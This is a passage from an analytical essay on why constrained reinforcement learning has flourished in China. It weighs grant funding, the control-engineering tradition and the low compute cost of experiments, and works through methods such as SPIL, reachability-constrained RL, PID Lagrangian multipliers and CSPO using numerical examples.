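The first paper is *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The second is *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and Cheng, 2023), a survey in the Chinese journal *Acta Automatica Sinica*. The second and third digits of an NSFC grant number usually give the year of the award, which would date the survey's grants to 2019 and 2021 and the driving paper's to 2022 and 2023.

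Public money did support this research, and some of it arrived at about the right time. We can't tell from the numbers alone what the researchers had promised to study. A team may win a grant for computer vision in cars and spend part of it on a student's constrained RL paper. Authors also acknowledge grants meant for other purposes, as the teaching grant shows.

NSFC also funds most other kinds of Chinese AI research. If nine in ten Chinese machine-learning papers acknowledged it, the same share among constrained RL papers would be no evidence of why researchers chose constraints. There would be better evidence that funding mattered if six in ten constrained RL papers acknowledged a grant specifically for robots or cars, compared with two in ten papers on other kinds of RL. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

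The state also supports research through the key laboratories it designates. Three of the driving paper's five authors belong to a Ministry of Education key laboratory for intelligent sensing and security at Hubei University. A fourth, Long Chen, belongs to two state key laboratories at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and to a company, Waytous. The fifth works in the United States. Such a laboratory can influence research for years through the people it hires and the equipment it buys, and a list of grant numbers would not show this.

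### Does a self-driving car need a cost limit?

Hu and colleagues give the best support for the third step of the argument. They turned to safe RL because a car that learns by trial and error may crash while learning. But they found the standard CMDP inadequate for driving, since a limit on expected cost still lets the car enter dangerous states.

They therefore kept the usual limit on long-term cost and added a short-term check. A second neural network looks at the car's next n states and gives a value of zero or less if all of them are safe, and a positive value if not. If the car is eight steps from a collision, a check that covers ten steps will flag the danger now, while one that covers five will not flag it until the car is closer. Each constraint has its own Lagrange multiplier, and the car learns to maximise

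reward − λ_long × (expected cost − limit) − λ_short × (value of the short-term check)

The paper reports a higher success rate than earlier methods in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Its claim that the method keeps the car safe during training is harder to accept, because the second network has to learn what is dangerous and λ_short rises only after a check has failed. The method therefore discourages dangerous states but doesn't rule them out.

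Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), at the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus, use constraints similarly in *Motion Planner with Fixed-Horizon Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Complex Autonomous Driving Scenarios*. They reward the car for reaching its destination and place separate constraints on safety and comfort. They report better results than planners based on fixed rules, imitation of human drivers or ordinary RL. The comparison also shows that driving laboratories have several other methods to choose from.

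Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Beijing Institute of Technology chose one of those other options. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Eco-driving Strategy for Connected Electric Vehicles at Signalized Intersection*, they wanted an electric car to save energy without running red lights. They added a safety layer that keeps the car's actions within bounds, and they rewrote the traffic-light rule as simple limits that change over time. In their experiments, the car committed no violations and used 11.03% less energy on average than one trained with conventional RL. This is safe RL for driving, but the agent doesn't have to learn to keep a total cost below d.

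The survey by Wang and colleagues suggests that this was not unusual. It gives example applications for each family of methods, and lists self-driving cars only under methods that change how the agent explores, for instance by using knowledge of its surroundings. It lists industrial process control and power systems under Lagrangian methods, and robot control under trust-region methods such as CPO. The examples are not exhaustive, and the Hubei and Harbin papers came later. But if demand from carmakers had created Chinese constrained RL, one would expect self-driving cars to be listed under Lagrangian methods by 2023.

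Two of the Chinese contributions have close links to driving. Linrui Zhang of Tsinghua was first author of both the P3O algorithm and SafeRL-Kit (2022), which Wang and colleagues describe as the first benchmark of its type for self-driving. Some of the people behind FISOR work in Tsinghua's School of Vehicle and Mobility, whose members had already published Feasible Actor-Critic, a constrained method for safety at every moment, in 2021. Work on vehicles plausibly led these researchers to constrained methods.

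FISOR also has roots in the power industry. In 2022, Xianyuan Zhan, one of its authors, helped develop CPQ, one of the earlier methods that FISOR was tested against. That year, he and both of his CPQ co-authors also published DeepThermal, which uses recorded data to improve combustion in thermal power stations. An operator can't let an agent experiment freely with a boiler, so power stations need safe learning from records much as cars do.

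The link to robotics and self-driving funding is weakest at Peking University, which has the most visible group. The group's OmniSafe is a general library, and the racing car in its Safety Gymnasium is one of many simulated bodies. The group's next major application of constraints was to chatbots, and it worked on robots that follow instructions only later. If robotics grants had led the group to the subject, one would expect the work on robots to have come before the work on chatbots.

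### The United States paid for it too

American funding programmes have focused more explicitly on the safety of learning machines than the Chinese guides did. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started Assured Autonomy in 2017 to find ways to guarantee the safety of vehicles and other machines that learn. In 2023, the National Science Foundation opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with about $20 million (around 140 million yuan), partly from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. That total is a quarter of what the Chinese ministry offered for all 22 of its tasks in 2020.

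DARPA had been funding self-driving research since its desert races of 2004 and 2005, long before China's AI plan. State funding for autonomous machines therefore can't by itself explain why constrained RL grew in China. If funding was the cause, China must have spent more, spread the money over more universities, or increased it faster than the United States did. The rapid growth of Chinese research on autonomy is consistent with all three.

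Growth of that kind would produce more constrained RL even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a country has 100 robotics laboratories and five study constraints. If new funding doubles the number of laboratories, ten will study constraints at the same share. Funding would explain a particular strength in constrained RL only if the share of laboratories studying constraints also rose, say from five in 100 to ten. At Tsinghua, work on vehicles may well have raised the share. For China as a whole, the evidence supports only the claim that the state paid for many more people to work on robots, cars and AI in general, and some of them chose constrained RL.

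## Did China's control-engineering tradition lead to it?

State funding doesn't explain why some researchers chose constrained RL, but their training might. Many Chinese universities have departments of automation or control, where students learn to keep machines within limits. Constrained RL has the same aim for machines that learn. There is good evidence that this background mattered for one group at Tsinghua, but much weaker evidence that it mattered for the software and language-model work at Peking University.

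Control engineers make machines behave as intended despite disturbances. Their basic tool is feedback, which means measuring a result, comparing it with a target and correcting the difference. A car's cruise control measures the speed and opens the throttle when the car slows on a hill. If it corrects too strongly or too late, the speed can swing up and down by growing amounts, so engineers study stability, the conditions under which such swings die out. They must also respect limits, since every motor has a maximum torque and every boiler a maximum pressure. In one common method, model predictive control, a computer finds the best short-term plan that obeys every limit, carries out the first step and plans again. The CMDP also involves finding the best behavior within limits, so the idea is familiar to engineers who have used this method.

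### From Qian Xuesen to the automation department

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology, published *Engineering Cybernetics* in English in 1954. In it, he treated the control of missiles, engines and other machines as a single science with its own theory. He returned to China in 1955. The government's 1956 science plan made automation one of four urgent priorities, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded an Institute of Automation. A Chinese edition of Qian's book followed in 1958. Universities later set up automation departments, including Tsinghua's in 1970.

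China's Ministry of Education now lists control science and engineering as a first-level discipline, like computer science or mechanical engineering. American universities usually spread their control engineers across departments of electrical, mechanical, aerospace and chemical engineering. Counting control departments or their students would therefore make the American field look smaller than it is.

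China's control-engineering discipline has traditionally included a branch called pattern recognition and intelligent systems, so many Chinese AI researchers work alongside control theorists and teach the same students. This contact may matter more than the discipline's size.

The Chinese-language survey of safe RL by Wang and colleagues came from such a department, the School of Information and Control Engineering at the China University of Mining and Technology. They submitted it to an automation journal in August 2022, so at least one control department had taken up the subject by then. But researchers in a control department are not necessarily control theorists. In their biographical notes, Wang Xuesong lists her main interests as machine learning and pattern recognition, and Cheng Yuhu lists his as machine learning and intelligent systems. Cheng earned his doctorate at the Academy's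 Institute of Automation.

### The multiplier as a controller

The usual rule for updating the Lagrange multiplier is already a feedback controller. It compares the measured cost with the limit and adjusts the penalty. Engineers would call this integral control because it adds up past errors. A PID controller, one of the most widely used kinds in industry, adds a proportional term, which responds to the present error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing.

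Stooke and colleagues applied all three terms to the multiplier. Let Δ be the cost minus the limit, I the running total of Δ (never below zero), and D the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Then

λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × D)

The engineer chooses the three constants K. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost falls from 45 to 15 over four updates. The table compares integral control alone with proportional-integral control. Both constants are 0.05, and there is no derivative term.

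| Cost | Δ | I | λ, integral only | λ, proportional and integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 35 | 10 | 30 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 0 | 30 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 15 | −10 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Integral control penalises the agent as heavily at a cost of 15 as at 45, so it keeps pushing the cost down long after it should have stopped. The proportional term makes the penalty strong while the violation is large and relaxes it sooner. But it can't hold the cost at the limit by itself. If the right value of λ is 1.5, a proportional term of this strength produces it only while the cost is 30 above the limit.

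The derivative term can penalize a rising cost before it reaches the limit. Suppose the cost rises from 10 to 20, still under the limit, and the running total is zero. With K_D = 0.1, the penalty weight λ is already 0.75.

Stooke and colleagues added this controller to PPO and tested it in Safety Gym. When the four-legged Doggo was trained to press buttons, its costs swung under the ordinary rule. Adding a proportional term damped the swings at every cost limit they tried, from 50 to 200. A much larger K_I also removed the swings, but λ then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward.

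They compared settings by adding up all the violations in a training run. Proportional control reduced this total in four tasks, covering all three of Safety Gym's robots, for values of K_I up to about 0.1. Above that, the fast integral term dominated. Each result averaged only four runs, but the benefit appeared over a wide range of settings, so lucky tuning is an unlikely explanation.

They also addressed changes in reward scale. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the right λ becomes ten times as large and the old constants no longer suit the task. To correct for this, they measured how strongly reward and cost each influence the policy and rescaled the cost's influence to match. Learning was then nearly the same whether they multiplied the rewards by 10 or by 0.1.

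Other researchers have had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between it and an ordinary Lagrangian version of TRPO, even after extensive tuning. In a task with the Car robot, both earned a reward of 2.91. PID control had a slightly lower average cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of 83 or more, compared with 64 for the ordinary method. *Saute RL* was promoting a rival algorithm, but PID control also did poorly in the Peking University benchmark, which was not. There, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier exceeded the limit in more navigation tasks than ordinary PPO-Lagrangian did. Control theory explains very well why the multiplier swings, but the remedy it suggests does not reliably produce safer agents.

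### Tsinghua's version

Shengbo Eben Li leads a group in Tsinghua's School of Vehicle and Mobility. Peng, Duan and colleagues, most of them from that school, applied the same control view to a stricter kind of safety in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021). They argue that a limit on expected cost is too weak for engineering, because a policy that only just meets it on average will exceed it roughly half the time. They instead use a chance constraint, which requires the probability of staying safe throughout the next N steps to be at least 1 − δ (99.9% for δ = 0.001).

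The error fed to the controller is the required probability minus the actual one, which the algorithm estimates from 4,096 simulated trips. Peng and colleagues point out that the two usual methods are controllers. A penalty in proportion to the current violation is proportional control, and the Lagrangian method is integral control. Their algorithm adds the two together.

Unlike an ordinary cost limit, a strict chance constraint can keep λ far too high for many updates, because probability cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the target is 99.9% and an early policy is safe only 49.9% of the time. One update then adds 0.5 to the running total. A perfectly safe policy beats the target by only 0.001, so it would take 500 updates to remove what the first one added. During those updates, the agent is more cautious than necessary.

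The remedy, integral separation, comes from ordinary control practice. While the error is large, the controller stops adding it to the running total and relies on the proportional term. In the simulations, the controller left errors above 0.2 out of the total, added 30% of the value of each error between 0.05 and 0.2, and added smaller errors in full. The method is called the separated proportional-integral Lagrangian (SPIL) after integral separation.

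SPIL also uses a model of how the vehicle moves, as control engineers usually do. The model lets the algorithm calculate how a small change in the policy would affect the chance of staying safe. This cannot be calculated directly if each trip counts only as safe or unsafe, because a tiny change in the policy usually does not change which trips are safe. SPIL therefore replaces the sharp boundary between safe and unsafe with a smooth curve for this step. It reached the required safety in about 250 iterations, at least five times faster than a version that used PPO without the model.

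In Peng and colleagues' main simulation, a car earns reward for driving fast and close behind another car whose speed varies at random. It must keep a gap of more than 2 metres for 40 steps of 0.1 seconds each. They tested required probabilities of 90% and 99.9% for keeping that gap, with five runs per method. The penalty method missed both targets at both weights tried, 12 and 80. The Lagrangian method more or less met them but oscillated at the 90% target. SPIL met both and earned more reward than the Lagrangian method.

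The margin was thin, and when the researchers varied SPIL's constants at the 90% target, the average probability of staying safe fell slightly short in 6 of the 13 settings, with a low of 88.2%. These misses are small given that the constants ranged over a factor of 16, but SPIL controls the probability only approximately.

They then put a policy trained on a simple model into a real two-wheeled robot. It had to follow a straight line while another robot moved around it, and to keep their centres at least 0.9 metres apart for 25 steps of 0.4 seconds with 99% probability. Each robot was treated as a circle with a radius of 0.4 metres, so the minimum gap between them was 10 centimetres. The learning robot received the other's current position and speed by radio, but had no information about where it would go.

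The robot went round a slow obstacle, stopped for a faster one, and avoided collisions in two trials in which the other robot tried to block or hit it. The robot used the same network in all five scenarios. It kept the required distance most but not all of the time, and five scenarios are far too few to test a probability of 99%. Still, few of the best-known Chinese papers on constrained RL include a test on a real machine.

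Peng and colleagues cite the Berkeley work, and their proportional-integral rule closely resembles the one used there, including the division of each policy update by 1 + λ. They added integral separation, the chance constraint and the use of a vehicle model, all standard ideas in control. A shorter version of their paper, *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), was a finalist for the best student paper award at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, where the audience would have known these ideas well.

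Li's career fits the control explanation. He has a first degree in mechatronics and automation and a doctorate in vehicle engineering, according to his Tsinghua University staff profile, *Shengbo Eben LI*. He teaches a graduate course called "Reinforcement Learning and Control" and lists optimal control among his research interests. He has also spent time at Stanford, Michigan and Berkeley, so not all of his training in control was Chinese.

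### Safe now, safe later

The group next required safety at every moment. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) defines the constraint in constrained RL with the reachability mathematics that Berkeley researchers had brought into RL.

Under the Berkeley rule, a state is safe if the safest possible policy could avoid an accident from there. Yu and colleagues instead check whether the policy now in training will avoid one. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and an obstacle is 15 metres ahead. At full braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If its present policy brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres and will crash. The state is safe under the best policy but not under the present policy, which therefore has to change.

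Maximum caution is necessary only where any other action would make an accident unavoidable, so the agent can pursue reward elsewhere.

The algorithm gives each state its own λ. In states where an accident is already unavoidable, λ would grow without limit, so the researchers cap it. They prove, under the usual assumptions for such proofs, that the algorithm converges to a safe policy that is the best among similar ones. Unless training starts from states all over the region where safety is possible, the algorithm does not find the whole region.

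Yu and Li later co-wrote FISOR, which applies a similar idea to recorded data. FISOR therefore belongs at least partly to the same line of work, so it is weaker evidence of wide Chinese interest than its other authors' affiliations suggest.

The group was still publishing on the subject in 2025. One paper that year introduced feasible policy iteration, which lets the agent explore only where its current policy can stay safe. Another, co-written by Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon, aims for zero violations. A slightly earlier method, feasible region iteration, scores each state as γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.9, a state five steps from a violation scores 0.59, one 20 steps away scores 0.12, and one that never leads to a violation scores 0.

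Such a score is the same for a light scrape and a serious crash. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) makes it grow with the size of the violation. Two of the three authors work in Shandong University's School of Control Science and Engineering, so the Tsinghua group's ideas have spread to a control department elsewhere in China.

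At each update, their algorithm finds two directions for changing the policy, one that increases reward and one that reduces risk, instead of weighing reward against risk with a multiplier. If more reward lies to the east on a map and less risk to the north-west, the two directions partly oppose each other. Removing from each the part that opposes the other leaves north-east and north, and any direction between those two increases reward and reduces risk.

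Hao and colleagues prove that small enough steps of this kind improve both, but the proof requires the two exact directions, and a network that learns from samples can only estimate them. In an emergency-braking problem simple enough to solve exactly, their policy remained safe from every starting state they tested and on average came within 1.05% of the best possible result.

### Control engineers in other countries

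All this shows that people trained in control can move easily into constrained RL, but that is true of control engineers anywhere, so it isn't evidence that China had an advantage. The PID multiplier came from Berkeley and OpenAI, as did much of what the Tsinghua group built on.

Wang and colleagues' survey shows how strong control research is abroad. It discusses eight works that use control theory's two main safety tools, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions. A barrier function is a penalty that rises so steeply near a dangerous boundary that it works like a wall. Seven of the eight works had first authors at institutions in the United States or Europe. The exception was a 2020 paper led by Yongliang Yang of the University of Science and Technology Beijing, who had co-authors in the United States.

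Chinese control researchers also contributed to this shared body of work. In 2018, An and colleagues, some of them at Tsinghua, used a PID controller to speed up the training of image-recognition networks. Stooke and colleagues cite that work. They also point to a 2000 paper on the limits of feedback, by Liang-Liang Xie and Lei Guo, a control theorist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as useful for future analysis. But nobody in China seems to have applied PID control to the multiplier before the Berkeley researchers did.

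The tradition explains why this happened in China only if control engineers there are more numerous relative to other AI researchers than elsewhere, or more likely to take up RL. The shared departments make the second plausible. The case would be strong if degrees in automation were much more common among Chinese researchers who write constrained RL papers than among their American counterparts, and also more common than among Chinese researchers who write other RL papers.

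The control tradition also doesn't easily explain the timing, because automation departments were already decades old by 2020. The most likely triggers are deep RL, which by then could handle the kinds of machines that control engineers care about, and the algorithms and tests published in 2017 and 2019. Li's group fits this account, since it published an earlier chance-constrained method in 2020, the same year as Li's lecture notes on RL and control.

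The control-engineering tradition explains better than state funding why China seems stronger at constraining AI than at interpreting it. Control students learn about limits, feedback and stability, which all apply to constrained RL, but their courses do little to prepare them to work out what the parts of a neural network represent.

### Cars and chatbots

The best-known Chinese work on constrained RL divides roughly by its authors' backgrounds. If control engineers had shaped all of Chinese constrained RL, most of it would probably address safety at every moment and use a model of the machine. A limit on average cost would be an odd choice for engineers used to keeping motors and boilers within hard limits.

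| Work | Main institution | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| SPIL | Tsinghua, vehicle school | Chance of a violation within N steps |
| Reachability-constrained RL | Tsinghua, vehicle school | Violation at any moment |
| FISOR | Tsinghua, partly the vehicle school | Violation at any moment |
| Hao and colleagues' method | Shandong, control school | Violation at any moment |
| P3O | Tsinghua, a different group | Average cost |
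| CUP | Zhejiang, with Peking | Average cost |
| Safe RLHF | Peking | Average cost |

This is a small selection, and P3O is an exception to the pattern because its first author also worked on self-driving cars. The Hubei driving method limits an average cost too, alongside its short-term check. Still, the groups closest to control engineering have mostly chosen the stricter kinds of safety.

The Peking University group came to constrained RL from multi-agent RL rather than control engineering. Yaodong Yang, who co-wrote most of the group's best-known papers, had worked in that field, and one of his early contributions to constrained RL was MACPO. The group's OmniSafe library includes the PID multiplier, but only as one of many algorithms, and nothing in the library required a background in automation.

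Control engineering has even less to do with the group's work on chatbots. A chatbot has no physical motion, so engineers can't use equations of motion to predict its next answer. A control engineer would recognise the multiplier in *Safe RLHF*, but OpenAI's code from 2019 already contained the same rule for updating it.

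## Is it popular because it is cheap to run and easy to publish?

The Peking University group had little background in control engineering, so something else must have drawn it to constrained RL. Part of the attraction may have been that the field offers a dependable way to produce papers. A student can train a small agent on modest hardware, compare its reward and cost with published figures, and submit the result to a conference. But this is equally true outside China, and several other AI subjects offer much the same.

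### What an experiment costs

The agents are tiny by current standards. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), the networks that estimate future reward and cost have hidden layers of 256 units. With 60 inputs and two hidden layers, such a network would have about 82,000 adjustable weights. The chatbot in *Safe RLHF* had seven billion, roughly 85,000 times as many.

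Those 82,000 weights fill a third of a megabyte. A chatbot with seven billion weights fills 14 gigabytes at the usual precision, and training it by standard methods takes about 112, because the computer also stores several other numbers for each weight. *Safe RLHF* also needs a reward model and a cost model, which would add 28 gigabytes if they are the same size as the chatbot. The larger version of Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) common in academic language research, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training the chatbot therefore takes several such GPUs, or methods that save memory but run more slowly.

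In constrained RL, the simulator often takes more computing time than the neural network. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) at Eindhoven University of Technology measured simulation speed on a server with a 72-core processor and one H100, a newer Nvidia GPU. Safety Gymnasium, which does most of its simulation on the processor, peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, depending on the task. Ten million steps take eight minutes to an hour at that speed. The researchers' own simulator runs on the GPU instead and peaked at 340,000 to about a million steps per second. They trained each agent for 500 million steps, which at peak speed take 8 to 25 minutes to simulate on their system and 7 to 46 hours in Safety Gymnasium.

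A fair comparison needs many such runs. *CSPO* compares twelve methods on nine tasks with five random seeds each, for a total of 540 runs. At five hours each, these would take 112 days on one machine or two weeks on eight. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full evaluation in two weeks on the single H100 and estimate that it would take close to a year in Safety Gymnasium. Trying a constrained RL idea on a few tasks therefore takes little compute, but testing it thoroughly takes much more.

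### Who has the chips?

Many academics who work on language models also use little hardware. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, though this probably understates the real number. For 140 papers, the researchers could compare the published number with the first author's own count, and 46% of those authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper indicated, while 15% said they had used fewer.

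Surveys of academics give similar results. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports that a typical academic AI researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. One of the most popular GPUs was the RTX 3090, a desktop card that cost $1,300. Most respondents used their GPUs to adapt or run existing models, or to train small ones. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop report, describes researchers who try out new methods on a single 48 GB GPU and then share a handful of university machines with eight A100s each.

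Federal support for American researchers is limited. A pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In the 2025 financial year, the NSF funded 19% of grant proposals, down from 26%. An American student with four GPUs can adapt a chatbot but can't train a leading one from scratch, so she has much the same practical reason as a student in Beijing to choose constrained RL.

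Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of Chinese universities. National figures suggest that computing power is scarce in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts China's share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about 40% at the start of 2022 and 15% in March 2025, when the United States had around 75%. The paper cautions that the 40% may come from gaps in its data. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that people in the Chinese industry described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Companies also lose engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips. But companies own much of this hardware, so neither source shows what a doctoral student at Peking University can use.

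Published papers come closer to an answer, and they suggest that a shortage of chips is not pushing Chinese researchers towards small experiments. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. It estimated computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs a paper reported by the theoretical speed of that type of GPU. The median rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equivalent to four A100s. Among papers involving China, 30.4% were in the top fifth for computing power in their year, the highest share of any country. If a shortage were holding Chinese researchers back, we would expect a share below 20%.

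Companies may account for much of this. The Chinese total includes papers with an author in industry, which reported 85% more computing power than comparable papers without one. The figures cover only papers that disclosed their hardware, and just 38.5% of the collection gave both the model and the number of GPUs. A Chinese university group without a corporate partner could still be short of chips. But nothing in the study suggests that Chinese AI researchers as a whole avoid work that needs a lot of computing power.

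Researchers with little hardware are also at less of a disadvantage in language research than they may fear. In the same study, papers that used ten times as much computing power ranked only 3.5 percentage points higher in citations among papers on the same topic from the same year. A student with a few GPUs could therefore stay in language research and still write papers that others cite.

### Before the chip controls

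Chinese research on constrained RL was already growing when the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so the controls did not start that growth. The Tsinghua vehicle group's chance-constrained method and the multi-agent algorithm MACPO both appeared in 2021. The first version of the CUP algorithm, *CUP* (2022), came out in February 2022, and the review by Gu and colleagues and the paper on P3O followed in May.

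The Peking University group then moved to much larger models, with *Safe RLHF* in 2023 and *SafeVLA* in 2025. If the group had chosen constrained RL to avoid needing powerful chips, the chip controls would have given it more reason to stay with small simulated robots. A shortage of chips may still have kept other groups in the subject, but it can't explain why Chinese researchers entered it.

### A recipe for a paper

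Kushwaha and colleagues say the CMDP has been the prevalent way to formulate safe RL in recent years. Because so many researchers solve the same mathematical problem, it is easy to compare a new method directly with the old ones. The first CUP paper does this in a table that shows, for CPO, projection-based CPO, FOCOPS and CUP, which optimisation problem each one solves and whether its practical algorithm relies on simplifying approximations.

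*CSPO*, by three researchers at the University of Luxembourg, is a good example of the recipe in 2026. They took nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, kept the usual cost limit of 25, and ran eleven existing methods in OmniSafe for comparison. Their new idea is a change to the multiplier. The usual λ reacts late to a violation, so they add a temporary extra penalty:

effective λ = λ + α × (excess cost) / (slope of the cost)²

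The slope measures how quickly the cost changes as the policy changes. The extra term disappears once the forecast cost is within the limit. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the excess the correction is meant to remove in one step.

Suppose the delivery robot goes fast on half its trips, so its average cost is 2.5 and the limit is 2. The average cost rises by 3 as the share of fast trips goes from 0 to 1, so the slope is 3. With α at 0.3 and a step size of 1, the extra term by itself lowers the share of fast trips from 50% to 45% and the cost from 2.5 to 2.35, which removes 30% of the excess. If the slope were 1, the share would fall by 15 percentage points instead of 5 for the same excess. A plain penalty instead changes the policy most where the cost is steepest, which is where overshooting is most likely.

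The paper then proves that, if reward and cost vary smoothly enough, the algorithm comes within a distance ε of a point where small changes no longer help, after a number of updates that grows as 1/ε⁶. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of updates by 64. The proof gives some reason to trust the design, but it isn't a practical way to decide how long to train a robot.

One idea can also produce several sets of results. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* introduces a different rule for updating the multiplier, tests it with PPO, and adds it to other Lagrangian algorithms in two further tasks. Researchers can repeat these steps with any new multiplier rule, because most of these algorithms use the multiplier in the same way.

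The table of reward and cost comes last. The figures below are for five of the twelve methods in *CSPO*, on a task where a car must reach a goal. APPO is a Lagrangian method with an added penalty.

| Method | Return | Cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 27.70 | 26.8 |
| IPO | 27.41 | 27.1 |
| CSPO | 27.11 | 24.0 |
| APPO | 26.00 | 24.97 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 6.23 | 24.6 |

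The winner depends on how one weighs return against cost. CSPO wins if any average cost above 25 disqualifies a method. PPO-Lagrangian wins if only the return matters or if an overshoot of 10% is acceptable. Its return is 0.59 higher than CSPO's and its cost is 1.8 over the limit, so it also wins if each unit of excess cost is penalized by less than about 0.33 of return.

The strict reading is the usual one, and it makes sense when a limit is a real boundary. But the limit of 25 is a convention inherited from Safety Gym, and a cost of 26 is not especially dangerous. PPO-Lagrangian's true average cost might also be within the limit, because the 95% confidence interval from five seeds runs from 24.8 to 28.8.

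CSPO doesn't win on every task under the strict reading either. With the simulated HalfCheetah body, it earned 2,008, while three other methods earned more than 2,700 and also kept to the limit. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that CSPO consistently achieves the best returns in tasks of this kind. The paper also proposes three new measures: how often a method breaks the limit during training, how quickly it recovers, and how much reward it keeps meanwhile. All three are useful, but each also gives a method another way to rank first.

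Some papers need no new experiments. Xie (2025), of Hunan University, published *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods in Robotics* in a conference series. The survey compares four algorithms by reprinting another group's OmniSafe results, and it would have been much harder to write if earlier researchers had not used common tasks.

### Who needs the papers?

The China Computer Federation, the country's professional society for computer science, sorts international conferences and journals into classes A, B and C. Chinese universities commonly use this list in hiring and promotion, and many have required doctoral students to publish before they graduate. Class A includes NeurIPS and ICML, two machine-learning conferences that have published many of the main papers on constrained RL.

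Such a requirement favours subjects with predictable results. A doctoral student who tries to invent a new theory of safety may have nothing to show after three years. If she instead changes the multiplier rule and tests it on nine standard tasks, she will at least have a full table of results, and her method has a fair chance of coming first on some tasks because no existing method wins on all of them.

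In February 2020, the Ministry of Education and the Ministry of Science and Technology tried to weaken this pressure by telling universities to stop treating counts of indexed journal papers as a direct measure of merit and to stop paying bonuses for them. Reviewers were to judge a few representative works instead. But the science ministry still classed papers presented at top conferences as high quality, so the reform reduced the value of additional minor articles much more than the value of a NeurIPS paper.

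There is little evidence of how the reform affected AI research. China's output of AI safety articles grew rapidly between 2019 and 2024, so the reform did not visibly slow it, though growth might have been faster without it. Tsinghua offers a small test of the degree requirement. In 2019, it stopped treating published papers as the only measure of a doctoral student's work and let each discipline set its own standards. Tsinghua researchers later produced P3O and FISOR, so such work evidently did not require a university-wide publication rule, although departments and future employers may have exerted the same pressure to publish.

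Western academics are also under pressure to publish. An American doctoral student who wants an academic job, for example, needs papers at NeurIPS and ICML. Allen and Taufer describe American assistant professors who must publish, teach and keep applying for grants, and whose universities often treat grant money as a sign of excellent research. They argue that such a professor may reasonably study what is fundable instead of what she thinks is most important. That could favour large and fashionable projects over work on small simulated robots, so the Western and Chinese systems may push researchers in somewhat different directions.

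### What the scores can hide

Easy comparisons are useful only if they are fair. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that beating plain PPO on safety proves little, because plain PPO ignores the cost. It recommends comparing a new method with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, a safety filter, a rule-based controller, and a cautious method that learns from recorded data. Yang and colleagues compared CUP with five other algorithms that learn by acting, and the Luxembourg group compared CSPO with eleven. Neither paper's main results include a rule-based controller, so they don't show whether an engineer needs RL at all.

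Researchers can also make a rival method look weak by tuning it badly, even unintentionally. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) gives an example. It tests a Lagrangian method with several settings before comparing it with the paper's own method. The figures below are for one cost limit on the larger of two maps, with three runs per setting.

| Step size of the multiplier | Average return |
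|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 |

These averages are what one would expect if all three runs had solved the task at the smallest step size, and two, one and none had solved it at successively larger ones. The paper used the setting with the fewest violations among those that solved the task, which is fair to the competing method. A less careful group that tried only 0.15 could have reported that Lagrangian methods fail completely.

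Tomilin and colleagues found less sensitivity to safety settings in their tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and FOCOPS stayed near the cost limit under most settings, but their reward depended heavily on ordinary PPO settings. One such setting restricts how far a single update can change the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods in a block-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. The original ranking was therefore not a reliable comparison of ways of handling constraints.

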